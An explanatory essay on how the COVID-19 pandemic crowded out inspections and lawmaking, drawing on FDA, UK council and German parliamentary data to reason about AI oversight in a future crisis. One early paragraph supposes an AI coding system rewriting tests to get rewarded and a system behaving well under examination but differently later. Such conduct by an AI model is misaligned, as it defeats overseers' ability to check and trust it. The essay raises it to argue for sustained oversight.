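# How COVID-19 crowded out other regulation and lawmaking, and what that implies for AI oversight

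## What crowding out means and why it matters for AI

When the COVID-19 pandemic began in early 2020, ministers, legislators and agency staff turned to lockdowns, hospital capacity, vaccines and economic rescue. Much of their ordinary work slowed or stopped. Inspectors visited fewer factories and restaurants, and some planned laws came late. Political scientists call this effect crowding out, meaning that work on one problem falls because another takes the attention, staff or time it needed. How easily that happens depends on policy bandwidth, the amount of public business that leaders, lawmakers and agencies can handle at once. *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Reduce Attention to Environmental Issues?* (2022) summarises the reasoning behind the idea: citizens and political systems can give priority to only a few issues at a time, and sudden crises tend to push the others aside.

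The claim is that a large crisis takes up lawmakers' and regulators' time and attention, so unrelated risks go unwatched. An engineered pandemic, meaning one whose pathogen people deliberately modified or built, would be a crisis of that size. On this view, it could weaken AI oversight when the public most needs it. AI oversight here means the testing, inspection, lawmaking and enforcement by which people outside an AI developer check its systems and can require changes.

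AI systems need outside checks largely because they may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their makers did not intend. This can happen without malice or carelessness, because developers train modern systems by rewarding outputs they like rather than writing the systems' aims line by line. For example, a programming system that is rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to rewrite the tests instead of producing working code. A capable system might also behave well while people examine it and differently afterwards, so a single check before release is not enough. If the people who would notice the change have moved to pandemic work, the fault can do damage for longer.

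COVID-19 offers only indirect evidence about how a crisis affects AI oversight, because governments had little of it to neglect in 2020. The EU was still preparing its AI law, which the European Commission delayed by one quarter, from late 2020 to early 2021 (*Adjusted Commission Work Programme 2020 Annex I*, 2020). Most of the evidence comes from older fields such as food, medicines, vehicles and the environment, where regulators had routines that the crisis could interrupt.

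### What regulators and lawmakers do

A regulator is a public body that sets or applies rules for private firms and checks that they follow them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, regulates medicines, medical devices and food. It requires manufacturers to run systems that keep their products safe, reviews applications to sell new medical products, and inspects plants. The *Resiliency Roadmap for FDA Inspectional Oversight* (FDA, 2021) describes three types of visit. Inspectors make a pre-approval visit when the agency needs one to decide on an application, a routine surveillance visit to check whether a working plant still meets the rules, and a for-cause visit when the agency has reason to suspect a serious problem. If they find violations, the agency can send warning letters, hold products at the border and return to see whether the firm has fixed them.

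*Drug Safety* (2024), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a problem that this work uncovered. In December 2022, the FDA began investigating infections from contaminated eye drops that had blinded some patients and killed others. Inspectors who went to the plant found that it had not followed its procedures for keeping microbes out.

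Regulators limit such visits even in normal years. In fiscal year 2019 the FDA had about 4,200 drug plants on its list and carried out about 1,700 inspections, choosing plants partly by risk. An uninspected plant therefore doesn't prove there is a crisis. A better sign is a growing backlog of required inspections, reviews or decisions that are past their due date. Outside checks on AI can take the same forms: rules on what developers must test, a review before release, examination of systems already in use, and penalties or orders to change a system.

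Laws take longer to make. A government or an individual legislator introduces a bill, a committee hears witnesses and suggests changes, and the full chamber votes. In many countries a second chamber then repeats the work before the head of state signs. In the European Union, the Commission drafts the proposal, usually after a public consultation and a study of its likely effects. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree on the text. Regulators may then need months or years to write the detailed rules.

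Each stage of lawmaking takes hours from particular people, so a bill can stall even if nobody opposes it. Legislatures can pass laws quickly, as the British Parliament did with the Coronavirus Act 2020 in under a week, but members find the time by setting other business aside.

### The pandemic in government, 2020 to 2023

The European Commission adopted its 2020 work programme on 29 January, the day before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 a public health emergency of international concern. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control's *COVID-19 pandemic 2020-2022* dates the pandemic from WHO's announcement of 11 March. The FDA stopped routine inspections at about the same time, limiting foreign inspections to what it called mission-critical work on 10 March and domestic ones on 17 March. By 27 May the Commission had rewritten its 2020 programme.

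The FDA resumed routine inspections in stages. In July 2020 it restarted some domestic inspections, using a rating of local infection trends to decide where it could safely send inspectors. Food Safety Magazine's *FDA update on standard operations for domestic inspections* (2021) reported that the agency began returning to standard domestic operations on 1 July 2021, while still prioritizing mission-critical work abroad. GAO found that in-person drug inspections, foreign and domestic, had largely resumed by March 2022.

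The formal emergency outlasted most of this disruption. On 4 May 2023 a WHO committee advised moving to long-term management of the disease (WHO, 2023). WHO ended the global emergency the next day, and the US public health emergency was due to expire on 11 May, as Healio's *WHO says COVID-19 no longer a global public health emergency* (2023) noted. The crisis lasted a little over three years by WHO's declarations, but about two years if measured by the disruption to the FDA's drug inspections. For studying crowding out, the period when an agency's own work was disrupted is the more useful measure.

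### Four channels

A crisis can reduce oversight by taking leaders' attention, drawing staff into other jobs, closing off physical access, or leading governments to relax duties on purpose. Any of these can leave the same backlog.

The loss of attention is easiest to see at the top of government. A minister who spends the week working on hospital capacity has little time to read draft rules on phone chargers. The European Commission's *Adjusted Commission Work Programme 2020* (2020) reports that by late May the Commission had adopted 291 decisions and other acts on the crisis, almost none of which it had planned. The Commission described this as a shift from long-term objectives to immediate crisis management.

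Staff reassignment takes away the people who check compliance. In Britain, local councils inspect cafés and restaurants under the supervision of the Food Standards Agency (FSA). In late August 2020, an estimated 46% of the English councils that replied to an FSA survey had moved at least half of their professional food staff to COVID-19 work (Jennings 2020, *Local Authority Delivery and Performance*). The queue of businesses awaiting inspection, including newly opened cafés, grew from 17,137 in December 2019 to 40,073 in September 2020.

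Losing access is different from lacking time, because an inspector who cannot fly to India cannot inspect a drug factory there, however much time she has. Packaging World's *GAO Makes Recommendations to Improve FDA Foreign Inspection Program* reported that the FDA made three foreign inspections of drug plants between March and 1 October 2020, compared with more than 600 over the same months in each of the two previous years. Travel looks like the main obstacle, because the FDA's office in China, whose staff did not need to fly in, made 31 inspections there between October 2020 and March 2021.

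Governments also relaxed duties on purpose. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle owners to be granted MoT exemption in battle against coronavirus* (2020) gave British car owners a six-month exemption from the MOT, a regular roadworthiness test, from 30 March 2020 so that they could still drive to work or the shops. Garages stayed open for essential repairs, so a shortage of mechanics does not seem to have been the reason. The government made tests compulsory again from 1 August, according to Which?'s *Coronavirus drivers to get six month MOT extension* (2020).

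The channels differ in whether more staff, or more of a leader's time, would have got the work done. When a crisis takes attention or staff, more of either would have helped, so the loss is evidence that governments have limited amounts of both. A closed border would have stopped inspections even if the agency had plenty of spare inspectors. A deliberate exemption is a choice about which risks to accept, and a government with plenty of officials might make the same choice.

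The boundary is less clear in practice, because officials sometimes relax a duty when they lack the staff to carry it out. The FSA let councils depart from their normal inspection schedule so that they could do urgent work first. This formally relaxed their duties, but much of the reason was a staff shortage, so it is at least partly evidence of limited bandwidth.

The distinction matters for AI. Examiners can test many AI systems remotely, so the collapse in foreign drug inspections is a poor guide to what would happen to AI testing. The experience of the councils' food teams is a better guide, since AI examiners are also specialists whom a government might want for other work.

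### What a convincing demonstration needs

The first evidence needed to show crowding out is a fall in work unrelated to the crisis. Totals can hide this fall because they include crisis work. For example, by 12 March 2021 the FDA had collected 347 samples of hand sanitiser and found more than 130 in violation of its requirements. This was real oversight, but the pandemic had made hand sanitiser urgent, so these figures don't show how much attention the FDA had left for everything else.

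Identifying crowding out also requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the crisis. The previous year's figure is the usual substitute, and it is good enough for a drop from over 600 inspections to three. For smaller changes, the choice of year can determine the result. The FDA's foreign drug inspections, for example, fell between fiscal years 2016 and 2018 and began to rise again in 2019, so the pandemic's effect could look larger or smaller depending on the baseline year.

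Researchers can test for crowding out more reliably when a crisis arrives on a particular day. *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) compares answers to a long-running German household survey before and after Chancellor Angela Merkel's address to the nation on 18 March 2020. This method, a regression discontinuity in time, assumes that nothing else relevant changed abruptly at that moment. The paper reports no crowding out of environmental concern and some sign that it became more intense, though it adds that this does not mean bandwidth is unlimited. The result covers only what citizens worry about, and a ministry may have no one free to work on climate even if the public still cares about it.

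A fall in regulatory activity against a good baseline is evidence of crowding out only if there is a specific reason to blame attention or staffing. The Food Standards Agency's *How we continue to support local authorities through challenging times* (2023) attributes the inspection backlog both to the closure of many food businesses and to councils' focus on the emergency. Timing helps to separate the two causes. In April 2020, under lockdown, councils issued 358 food hygiene ratings, against 12,394 a year earlier. Business closures and the FSA's own advice to limit visits can account for most of that fall. In September, after restaurants had reopened and the agency had asked councils to resume visits, the figure was 6,917, against 15,749 a year earlier. The remaining gap fits better with a shortage of staff, though councils could still defer low-risk visits, and Jennings adds that many food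 teams were short of people before the pandemic.

The European Commission's delays are harder to interpret because limited capacity was only part of the explanation its officials gave. They said they needed time to learn from the crisis, consult properly and let others discuss the proposals, while still handling a health emergency.

A count of missed visits does not measure the harm from missing them. Nearly two-thirds of the food hygiene visits due in 2020/21 were to businesses in the two lowest-risk categories, where at least 98% already met acceptable standards. Jennings judged that postponing these visits might do little damage at first but would worsen compliance if it went on for long. To blame the eye-drop infections on the pandemic, one would have to show that the FDA had postponed a visit to that plant and that the visit would have caught the fault. An AI regulator would need a record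 like the councils' risk categories to know which checks it could safely postpone.

Recovery takes time because returning to the normal rate of work stops a backlog from growing but does not clear it. Clearing it takes a rebound, a period of above-normal attention to the neglected area. In fiscal year 2023, the FDA still carried out 36% fewer drug inspections than in 2019. The agency attributed part of the shortfall to a lack of investigators, who were leaving over travel, pay and workload faster than it could replace them. It is hard to say how much of the shortfall COVID-19 caused, because in December 2019 GAO had already linked falling inspection numbers to unfilled posts.

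## Theories of limited political attention

The FDA's drug inspections were still below their 2019 level in 2023, which raises the question of whether a field neglected during a crisis regains attention afterwards. Political scientists were debating this long before COVID-19. Their theories all assume that political attention is limited, but they differ on how a crisis affects other issues. Most are meant to explain changes in policy, such as new laws, so they apply less directly to routine work like inspections.

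### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The oldest of these theories is about the public. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that American public attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for long, even if the problem is very important. Anthony Downs, an economist, was writing when public interest in the environment had risen much faster than the environment itself had changed, and he wanted to know how long the interest would last. His answer was an issue-attention cycle of five stages, which vary in length but almost always follow the same order:

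1. The pre-problem stage. A harmful condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but most people pay little attention. Conditions are usually far worse at this point than when the public takes an interest. Downs gave American racism, poverty and malnutrition as examples.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Often after dramatic events, such as the riots of 1965 to 1967, the public becomes alarmed and also confident that society can fix the problem quickly. Pressure on American politicians to claim that they can solve everything feeds this confidence.
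3. Realising the cost of progress. People gradually see that a real solution would take a great deal of money and large sacrifices, partly because the arrangements that cause the harm also benefit millions of people. Cars cause congestion and smog, for example, but their owners value the mobility.
4. Gradual decline of interest. Some people become discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the problem, and others get bored. By now another issue is usually entering stage two, and its novelty gives it a stronger claim on attention.
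5. The post-problem stage. The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals. Sometimes part of it becomes attached to whatever problem is dominant at the time.

Downs did not expect every problem to follow this path. He thought those that do generally have three features to some degree. First, a minority suffers from the problem much more than most people do. That minority may number in the millions but is usually less than 15% of the population. Second, the arrangements that cause the suffering bring real benefits to a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is, as happened with the riots once television stopped showing them every night.

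COVID-19 fits these conditions poorly. It threatened or confined almost everybody and supplied dramatic news for months. Attention to it did eventually fall, but boredom with a minority's problem is a weak explanation for that. The cycle is more useful for understanding the issues that the pandemic pushed aside, because Downs also considered what survives when attention moves on. Governments often create institutions and programmes while interest is high, and he observed that these "almost always persist". The US government set up the Office of Economic Opportunity early in its War on Poverty, and the office was still running some successful programmes after poverty had faded as a public issue, though with far less money than a decisive reduction in poverty would have required. If Downs was right, a crisis does more damage to a field that has no law or agency yet than to one that already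 has them. AI oversight in 2020 was closer to the first kind.

The link between public interest and government action is looser than Downs's essay might suggest. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested his idea on US federal organisations and found some support for it, as their activity peaked during the height of public concern or just after it. But Good Authority's *How policymakers ignore the public's priorities* describes a study of 268 scholarly histories of American domestic policy since 1945, which found that an issue was no more likely to produce significant new laws, executive orders, agency rules or court decisions when the public ranked it as the country's most important problem. The first study measures organisational activity and the second measures significant policy changes, so both may be right. Still, public interest doesn't settle whether a bill survives or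 stalls, which depends more on the people inside government.

### Punctuated equilibrium

In 1993 the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones published a theory about governments' limited attention. They called it punctuated equilibrium, after an idea in evolutionary biology, because policies tend to stay almost the same for long periods and then change sharply in a short time. In *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (2006), True, Jones and Baumgartner wrote that "stasis, rather than crisis" is the normal state of most policy areas.

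The stability comes from how governments divide their work. A policy subsystem is the group of specialised officials, lawmakers and interest groups that runs one policy area. Fisheries specialists can deal with fishing quotas while transport specialists deal with railways, so a government handles both at once. Political scientists call this parallel processing. Each area has its own fairly small group, which stays in control for years and mostly makes small adjustments.

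Some decisions need the whole organisation. A plenary session, a meeting of the full parliament, has to vote on what committees propose, and a cabinet has to settle questions that have become too urgent or contested for specialists. Bodies like these take up one or a few matters at a time, which is called serial processing. *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (Policy & Politics, 2024) discusses the move from parallel to serial processing, which researchers call the serial shift. When leaders give an issue priority, they also give priority to its advocates and to the conflicts that come with it, so taking up an issue demands more of them than time.

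Large reforms usually have to pass through this narrow point. A policy area may therefore go years without a major change while problems accumulate, then change abruptly when its turn comes. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Jones and five co-authors looked for this pattern in several countries. They found that the sizes of policy changes had high kurtosis, meaning there were more tiny changes and more very large ones than in a bell curve, which the sizes should roughly follow if governments responded in proportion to events. Kurtosis was higher in institutions where decisions are harder to reach.

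Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont (2025) restate the theory in *Policymaking in times of crisis*, writing that leaders lack the capacity to respond to problems in proportion to their importance. Leaders pick a few problems and leave the rest to officials, who use standard operating procedures and may lack the authority for important decisions. On this view, overload is permanent because some part of government is always in crisis, and a pandemic adds to an existing backlog. They suggest that policymaking in a crisis may not be so different from policymaking in normal times. This is a reason not to blame COVID-19 for every bill that stalled in 2020, since plenty would have stalled anyway.

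When President Donald Trump declared an emergency to help fund a wall on the Mexican border, the US Congress spent time reconsidering the powers it had delegated to the president and left many other problems unaddressed, according to Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021). They attribute this kind of gridlock to the committee system's limited capacity to process information, whereas many observers blame partisan division. The disagreement matters for crowding out because extra committee staff would ease a shortage of capacity but do little about hostility between parties.

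### How a crisis connects separate fields

Punctuated equilibrium explains why a policy field changes in bursts, but researchers mostly applied it to one field at a time. After a mass shooting, for example, they would study gun control and ignore telecommunications. *What has happened and what has not happened due to the coronavirus* (Knill and Steinebach, 2022) argued that this approach misses how a crisis affects other fields. Even unrelated fields such as gun control and telecommunications need time from the same cabinet and parliament.

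Suppose that a government and its parliament can manage twenty major reforms a year, and that a pandemic takes up eight of them. Advocates in every field compete for the other twelve places, and the easiest way to win one is to present a reform as part of the crisis response. Knill and Steinebach call a policy area crisis-proximate if advocates can do this and crisis-remote if they can't easily do it. Skilful framing helps, but the facts limit it. Unemployment and aid to struggling industries are easy to connect to COVID-19, while equal rights for same-sex couples are much harder. The first two predictions are therefore that crisis-proximate areas will see more policy change than before the crisis and that crisis-remote areas will see less.

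The third prediction, from Knill and Steinebach, is that the fields that went without reform will not rebound after the pandemic. The eight places become free, but nothing directs them to those fields. According to punctuated equilibrium, a field reaches the top of the agenda mainly through a shock of its own, and two years without reform do not provide one. If a field that usually gets two reforms a year gets none for two years, it stays four reforms behind once the usual rate resumes, and some of those reforms may never happen.

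A policy area that has lost attention can regain it through a new crisis. German energy policy lost attention during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, then gained much more in the early 2010s, after the Fukushima nuclear accident gave anti-nuclear campaigners a crisis of their own. Environmental policy also regained attention in the 1980s, when Germans noticed that their forests were dying. Knill and Steinebach's counts of bills in the German parliament broadly fit all three predictions, though most of the shifts in 2020 and 2021 were modest.

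Knill and Steinebach measure attention by agenda share, the percentage of all proposals, questions or bills in a period that concern one policy area. If one area's share rises, the combined share of the others must fall. Suppose a parliament considers 200 bills, ten of them environmental, so the environment's share is 5%. If an emergency adds 50 bills and removes none, that share falls to 4%, although lawmakers have done as much environmental work as before. Falling shares are therefore evidence of crowding out only if the total stays roughly fixed.

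Earlier work from the same research group, *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change* (Fernández-i-Marín, Hurka and colleagues, 2019), found that economic crises made change more gradual in policy areas remote from the crisis. Large reforms in those areas became less likely, but the ones that did happen tended to be extreme. One plausible reading is that neglected problems pile up until a government has to overreact. *Political institutions, punctuated equilibrium theory, and policy disasters* extends similar reasoning, arguing that political systems that let errors accumulate will suffer more avoidable disasters. If so, counting the bills that a crisis delays may understate the harm caused by the delay.

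### Crises as opportunities

John Kingdon, another American political scientist, offered a more hopeful account in 1984. He thought that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely independently, but occasionally line up and briefly open a policy window. Policy entrepreneurs, who have been promoting a proposal and waiting for such a moment, then attach it to the problem getting attention, even if it fits poorly. Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont compare these people to surfers waiting for a wave, and note that this habit makes it hard to predict which solution will be attached to which crisis.

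Kingdon expects advocates to tie their reforms to a crisis, as do Knill and Steinebach, but they differ on what happens to other reforms. If the linked reforms add to ordinary business, a crisis increases lawmaking overall, but if they replace it, they come at the expense of other legislation. The outcome may depend on which resource is scarce. Governments can borrow money to hire more staff in an emergency, but they can't give the cabinet more time.

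Some of the work that Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont collected shows that crises can add resources. A study of county budgets in one American state found that poorer counties in particular used federal COVID-19 money to expand their spending dramatically. Crises do not always bring such money, though, and European governments that responded to COVID-19 with investment had responded to the eurozone debt crisis with austerity. Bevan and Greene studied British statutory instruments, the secondary legislation that ministers make under existing acts, from 1987 to 2022. They found that output, by contrast, fell steeply in nearly all policy areas after the 2015 change of government and the Brexit crisis that followed. A fall this broad is more consistent with an overloaded civil service than with some policy areas gaining attention at the expense of others.

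Research on Israel is evidence against the simplest account of crowding out, in which leaders clear other items from their agendas in an emergency. Over more than 21 years of cabinet meetings and three national crises, prime ministers rarely made last-minute changes to the agenda, apparently because coalition partners had negotiated it beforehand. But an item can stay on the agenda and still get little of ministers' time or attention.

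Knill and Steinebach also concede that losing attention can help a reform. Parties may use a prominent issue to distinguish themselves from one another, and the resulting polarisation can limit reform to marginal changes. They may be more willing to compromise on an issue that matters less to their strategy. A technical bill on product testing could therefore pass more easily while the press is focused on something else. Knill and Steinebach still think that major change needs top-level attention more often than not. That seems right for bills that impose large costs on powerful firms, because a government has to devote time and call in favours to pass them.

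### Work that runs without leaders' attention

Most oversight is routine work rather than major reform. Inspections required by law go ahead when they are due, without a minister having to think about them. The theories of attention are fairly reassuring about this work. Downs would expect inspectorates to outlast the public interest that created them, perhaps on small budgets. Punctuated equilibrium implies that inspections continue under standard procedures, while anything that needs a decision from above, such as new powers or a larger budget, has to wait. Knill and Steinebach's predictions concern changes to policy, so they do not apply to existing inspections. Kingdon's account implies no loss either, and a possible gain if someone uses the crisis to argue for more inspectors.

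That forecast failed for English councils' food inspections during COVID-19. It holds as long as governments do not cut the capacity to implement existing measures, a condition that Knill and Steinebach mention only in passing when they explain why the public rarely notices that a field has lost attention. Councils moved food officers to pandemic duties, which left too few to carry out routine inspections. Theories of attention can help to explain why leaders made that choice, but the number of missed inspections depends on how many officers moved and for how long.

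The distinction between parallel and serial processing does apply inside agencies. An agency's offices normally work side by side, as a government's departments do, but its head can deal with only a few large questions at a time. When the FDA paused routine inspections in March 2020, it made a single decision for many teams. A large enough crisis can therefore interrupt routine work from within, even if the cabinet never discusses it.

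Inspections also recover differently from bills. A postponed bill has no due date and needs a sponsor or a shock to bring it back, while an overdue inspection stays on a list that the agency can return to when staff come back. But clearing the list takes extra staff, and ministers or legislators must approve the money for them. The inspectorate then has to compete for leaders' attention again, so the no-rebound prediction applies to it as much as to any bill. In AI oversight, tests that a law requires by a certain date could likewise resume on their own, while voluntary testing programmes that rely on a minister's interest would probably have to regain that interest.

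## Counts of what lawmakers worked on

Theories of limited attention predict that a crisis draws lawmakers towards fields related to it and that the neglected fields do not catch up later. Researchers can check both predictions by counting what legislatures work on. Knill and Steinebach did this for the Bundestag, the lower house of the German parliament, in the case of COVID-19.

### Proposals to the Bundestag

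Knill and Steinebach chose Germany because they expected displacement to be weak there. Its strong bureaucracy and well-developed committees can handle many issues at once, so an effect that appears in Germany should appear in other advanced democracies too. They counted proposals rather than finished laws because a law can take years to pass and is harder to tie to a particular crisis. Proposals are still a fair guide to what becomes law, since about three-quarters of the 731 that the Bundestag discussed in its 2013–2017 term passed.

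They sorted the proposals using the topic codes of the Comparative Agendas Project, an international network that codes political texts into the same topics so that researchers can compare countries and periods. They used an existing dataset for 1975 to 2013, coded 2014 to 28 February 2021 themselves, and kept 20 policy areas. They then compared each area's share of the agenda in 2020 and early 2021 with its 2016–2019 average.

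They measured each change relative to the area's starting share. A rise of three percentage points is a 100% gain for an area that starts with 3% of proposals, but a 20% gain for one that starts with 15%. This keeps large areas from dominating the results but makes the figures for small ones volatile. An area with 1% of 300 proposals has three, so two more would raise its share by about two-thirds.

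The share for domestic commerce, which includes support for businesses, rose 252%. Agriculture's share rose 41%, education's 38%, government operations' 32% and social welfare's 24%. Immigration's share fell the most, by 70%, followed by international affairs (29%), civil rights (27%), technology (26%) and environment (24%). Eight areas gained share, and twelve lost share or stayed level.

Knill and Steinebach read all 375 proposals from the period to see whether the pandemic explained these shifts. Of these, 85 (23%) cited it as a reason. One changed insolvency law so that companies struggling because of the pandemic could keep trading, and another cut value added tax from 19% to 16%. Areas with more such proposals had larger gains in share, on average about seven percentage points per proposal.

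That link is weaker evidence than it looks. A pandemic proposal also counts towards its area's share, so some correlation is automatic. With only 20 areas, one that gained 252% can strongly affect a fitted line. The pandemic label is also uncertain, because a sponsor can attach an unrelated reform to a crisis bill. Kosowska-Gąstoł and Stolicki, in *The Politics of Pandemic Lawmaking*, set out to study this kind of bundling in Poland, the United States, Britain, Germany and Austria.

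Health's share of Bundestag proposals did not rise even during the pandemic. After the Bundestag declared a health emergency, the government adopted most health measures by executive order, and the 16 states decided most restrictions on personal freedom. A count of Bundestag proposals includes neither kind of decision, so it misses much of the work that occupied ministers and their officials, who also draft most of the bills that parliament receives.

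### What a falling share can hide

A topic's smaller share of the agenda shows that lawmakers did less work on it only if the total stays roughly fixed, and in Germany the total rose. The Bundestag received 375 proposals in 14 months, or about 321 a year, compared with an average of 222 a year from 2014 to early 2021. Without the 85 pandemic proposals, the remaining 290 come to about 249 a year, still 12% above that average.

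If 222 a year is also a fair figure for 2016–2019, the shares translate into numbers of proposals as follows.

| Policy area | Change in agenda share | Implied change in proposals per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immigration | −70% | −57% |
| International affairs | −29% | +3% |
| Civil rights | −27% | +6% |
| Technology | −26% | +7% |
| Environment | −24% | +10% |

On this estimate, only immigration received fewer proposals than before. Lawmakers introduced slightly more proposals on technology and the environment, although both made up a smaller share of the agenda. The estimate is fragile, because if the Bundestag received more than about 245 proposals a year in 2016–2019, the number fell in all five areas.

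The electoral cycle makes the comparison harder. Unfinished bills lapse at the end of the Bundestag's four-year term, and a new government needs time to prepare its own, so proposals tend to cluster in the middle of a term. The pandemic months fell in the third year of a term and the start of the fourth. The 2016–2019 baseline included the 2017 election and the long coalition talks that followed, so its average is too low a benchmark for 2020. If a normal mid-term year brings more than 249 proposals, ordinary lawmaking did fall during the pandemic.

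The count's timing could also hide a loss. It starts in January 2020, about two months before Germany's first lockdown, so it includes some ordinary weeks. Because ministries spend months drafting a bill, a reform that officials stopped working on in April 2020 might otherwise have reached the Bundestag in the summer of 2021, after the count ended.

Knill and Steinebach suspect that the German parliament has an upper limit on what it can process, partly because the number of proposals did not surge after the 2008–2009 financial crisis. The pandemic rate is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on the number of bills, but a limit on attention could still exist, because lawmakers can handle more bills by spending less time on each. In a bill count, a two-page deadline extension also counts as much as a new regulatory code. New codes matter more for AI oversight, and a parliament busy with short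 emergency bills may lack the capacity for them.

Some of the lost share may also reflect deliberate limits on parliamentary agendas rather than a shortage of time. According to openDemocracy, the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, listed Germany among the countries that restricted their agendas to urgent or COVID-19 matters. Legislators presumably adopted such limits because they could not meet as usual.

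### How unusual the shifts were

Agenda shares change every year, even without a pandemic. To measure each area's normal fluctuation, Knill and Steinebach compared its average share over four years with its share in the fifth, starting with 1976–1979 against 1980 and moving forward one year at a time, then averaged the sizes of the gaps. During the pandemic, only five of the 20 areas moved by more than their normal fluctuation, most notably domestic commerce, immigration and culture.

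They got much the same result when they used the median gap instead of the average. By definition, about half of past changes exceed the median, so roughly ten areas should be above it in an ordinary year. Most German policy areas were therefore calmer than normal in 2020. Knill and Steinebach suggest that the pandemic narrowed the scope for change, which would fit crowding out. There could also be a simpler explanation, since shares calculated from more proposals vary less by chance.

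They also checked whether the areas that lost share had simply finished their major reforms before the crisis. Five areas had received at least one and a half times their long-run share in 2016–2019: civil rights, culture, energy, international affairs and technology. Without them, the link between gains and pandemic proposals stayed the same size, but its p-value rose from below .05 to .055, meaning that chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 5.5% of the time. Crossing the conventional 5% threshold matters little in itself, especially since removing five of 20 areas makes any result less certain.

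The list of excluded areas matters more for AI, because it contains three of the five areas with the largest losses. Technology, which covers telecommunications and computing, lost a quarter of its share after unusually busy years, so it may have been returning to normal. Immigration and the environment are cleaner cases, although closed borders reduced arrivals, which may have made new immigration rules less pressing. The German figures are thus weak evidence that COVID-19 crowded out laws on digital technology.

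### Whether neglected areas caught up

Knill and Steinebach wrote during the pandemic, so they could not test for a rebound after it. Instead, they studied four earlier economic crises in Germany: the downturns of 1982 and 1994, the end of the dot-com boom in the early 2000s, and the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. For each of the 20 areas, they compared the change in agenda share during the crisis with the area's share over the next four years, measured against its long-run average. This gave them 80 observations.

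The fitted line between each area's change in share during a crisis and its share afterwards was flat, so neglected areas generally got no extra attention to make up for the lost years. Housing and education lost share in all four crises, so the missed years may have added up for them. A second check, using the periods around the next federal elections, gave similar results.

Three cases broke the pattern by rising to more than twice their average share after the crisis. Environmental policy lost nearly all its share in the early 1980s and then reached 2.16 times its average. Energy lost 43% of its share during the financial crisis and then reached 2.13 times its average. Both recoveries followed new shocks, the dying forests and the Fukushima accident. Foreign trade lost 67% of its share in the 1990s and then reached 2.19 times its average, but this rise had little to do with crisis politics.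 Germany needed new trade agreements and laws after the Soviet Union collapsed and the European single market opened.

All of this evidence comes from recessions, and COVID-19 differed from them in ways that could affect how soon neglected fields recover. It disrupted parliamentary meetings as well as budgets, and governments borrowed heavily to pay for their response. A neglected field might catch up sooner once meetings resume, or later if repaying the debt dominates politics. The flat line is a reason to doubt that attention returns by itself, but not a basis for predicting what happened after 2021.

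A direct test of that requires data from later years, which new events complicate. In *SpeakGer*, Lange and Jentsch (2024) applied a topic model, which groups texts by the words they share, to speeches from Germany's 16 state parliaments. One topic covered the pandemic from 2020. Another had been about refugees but was about the war in Ukraine by 2022. Any German policy field that revived or faded that year could have done so because of the war as much as the end of the pandemic.

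Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research*, sorted more than 8 million speeches from 28 European parliaments into the Comparative Agendas Project's topics, using a program trained on texts that a language model had labelled. The data are enough to repeat the German comparison elsewhere, but most of the speeches date from 2015 to mid-2022, which leaves little time after the pandemic to look for a rebound. Topic labels are also uncertain, even when people assign them. Human coders who labelled the same Croatian speeches had agreement scores between 0.59 and 0.68, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

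### Rules adopted in thirteen countries

Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues avoided the problem with shares by studying the rules that governments had in force. For each field they made a grid, with the things a government might regulate along one side and the tools it might use along the other. Suppose the targets are emissions from cars and from factories, and the tools are a tax and a legal limit. A government that taxes both has filled two of the four squares, or 50%. The real grid for environmental policy had 624 squares. Because each field has its own grid, a government can fill more squares in all of them at once.

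The study covered Switzerland and twelve EU countries, including Britain, from 1980 to 2010. Any full year in which a country's economy shrank counted as a crisis, which gave 45 crisis events. The study compared social policy, the field closest to economic matters, with environmental policy, which was further away, and morality policy, such as rules on abortion and euthanasia, which was the furthest.

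During crises, the amount by which governments changed their rules varied less from year to year. The variance of the yearly changes fell by 58% in social policy, 67% in environmental policy and 83% in morality policy. As the theory of crowding out predicts, the drop was largest in morality policy, the field most remote from the crises, though the difference between social and environmental policy was small.

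The few large reforms that did happen were clearly more extreme than usual in social policy and somewhat more so in environmental policy, but not reliably so in morality policy. An economic crisis therefore gave reformers an opening mainly where they could connect their proposal to the economy. Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues cite Germany's Hartz IV welfare reforms, which Chancellor Gerhard Schröder presented as essential for recovery. The measure also counts removing rules as change, so an extreme change can mean that rules were removed. AI regulation probably resembles environmental policy, since companies can argue in a recession that it costs them money.

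Shortage of money is the main alternative explanation, because a government without funds may do less even if ministers have time. The analysis controlled for public debt and for the strict budget rules that Denmark, Sweden and Switzerland had in some of those years. The main results held, although budget rules made some of the effects stronger. The study does not cover enforcement or changes in how strict a rule is, so a government that kept an emission limit but doubled the permitted amount would be recorded as making no change.

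### Questions in the Italian parliament

Italy's parliament allows a comparison between an agenda of fixed size and one without a limit. Members can submit as many written questions as they like, but at question time each party group may ask only one per weekly session. *Under pressure* (Cavalieri, Kushi and Russo, 2025) compared the two from 2005 to 2022 by calculating the share of questions about health, the economy and immigration in each half-year.

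During the pandemic, health's share of written questions doubled compared with the second half of 2019. At question time it rose only slightly, mostly in 2021, while the economy's share increased. The small rise in health's share is surprising, because a party with one question a week might be expected to ask about the most urgent problem. The coding probably explains part of it. Each question gets a single topic, so one about aid for small businesses closed by lockdown counts as economic. Parties may therefore have spent much of question time on the pandemic without raising health's share.

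The results support crowding out only indirectly. Parties with a single question must give up other subjects to ask about a crisis, whereas members submitting written questions can add more. But the published shares cover only the three crisis topics, so they don't show which subjects parties dropped. Cavalieri and colleagues also found that news coverage was the best predictor of written questions about health, while the death rate did not predict attention to health in either setting.

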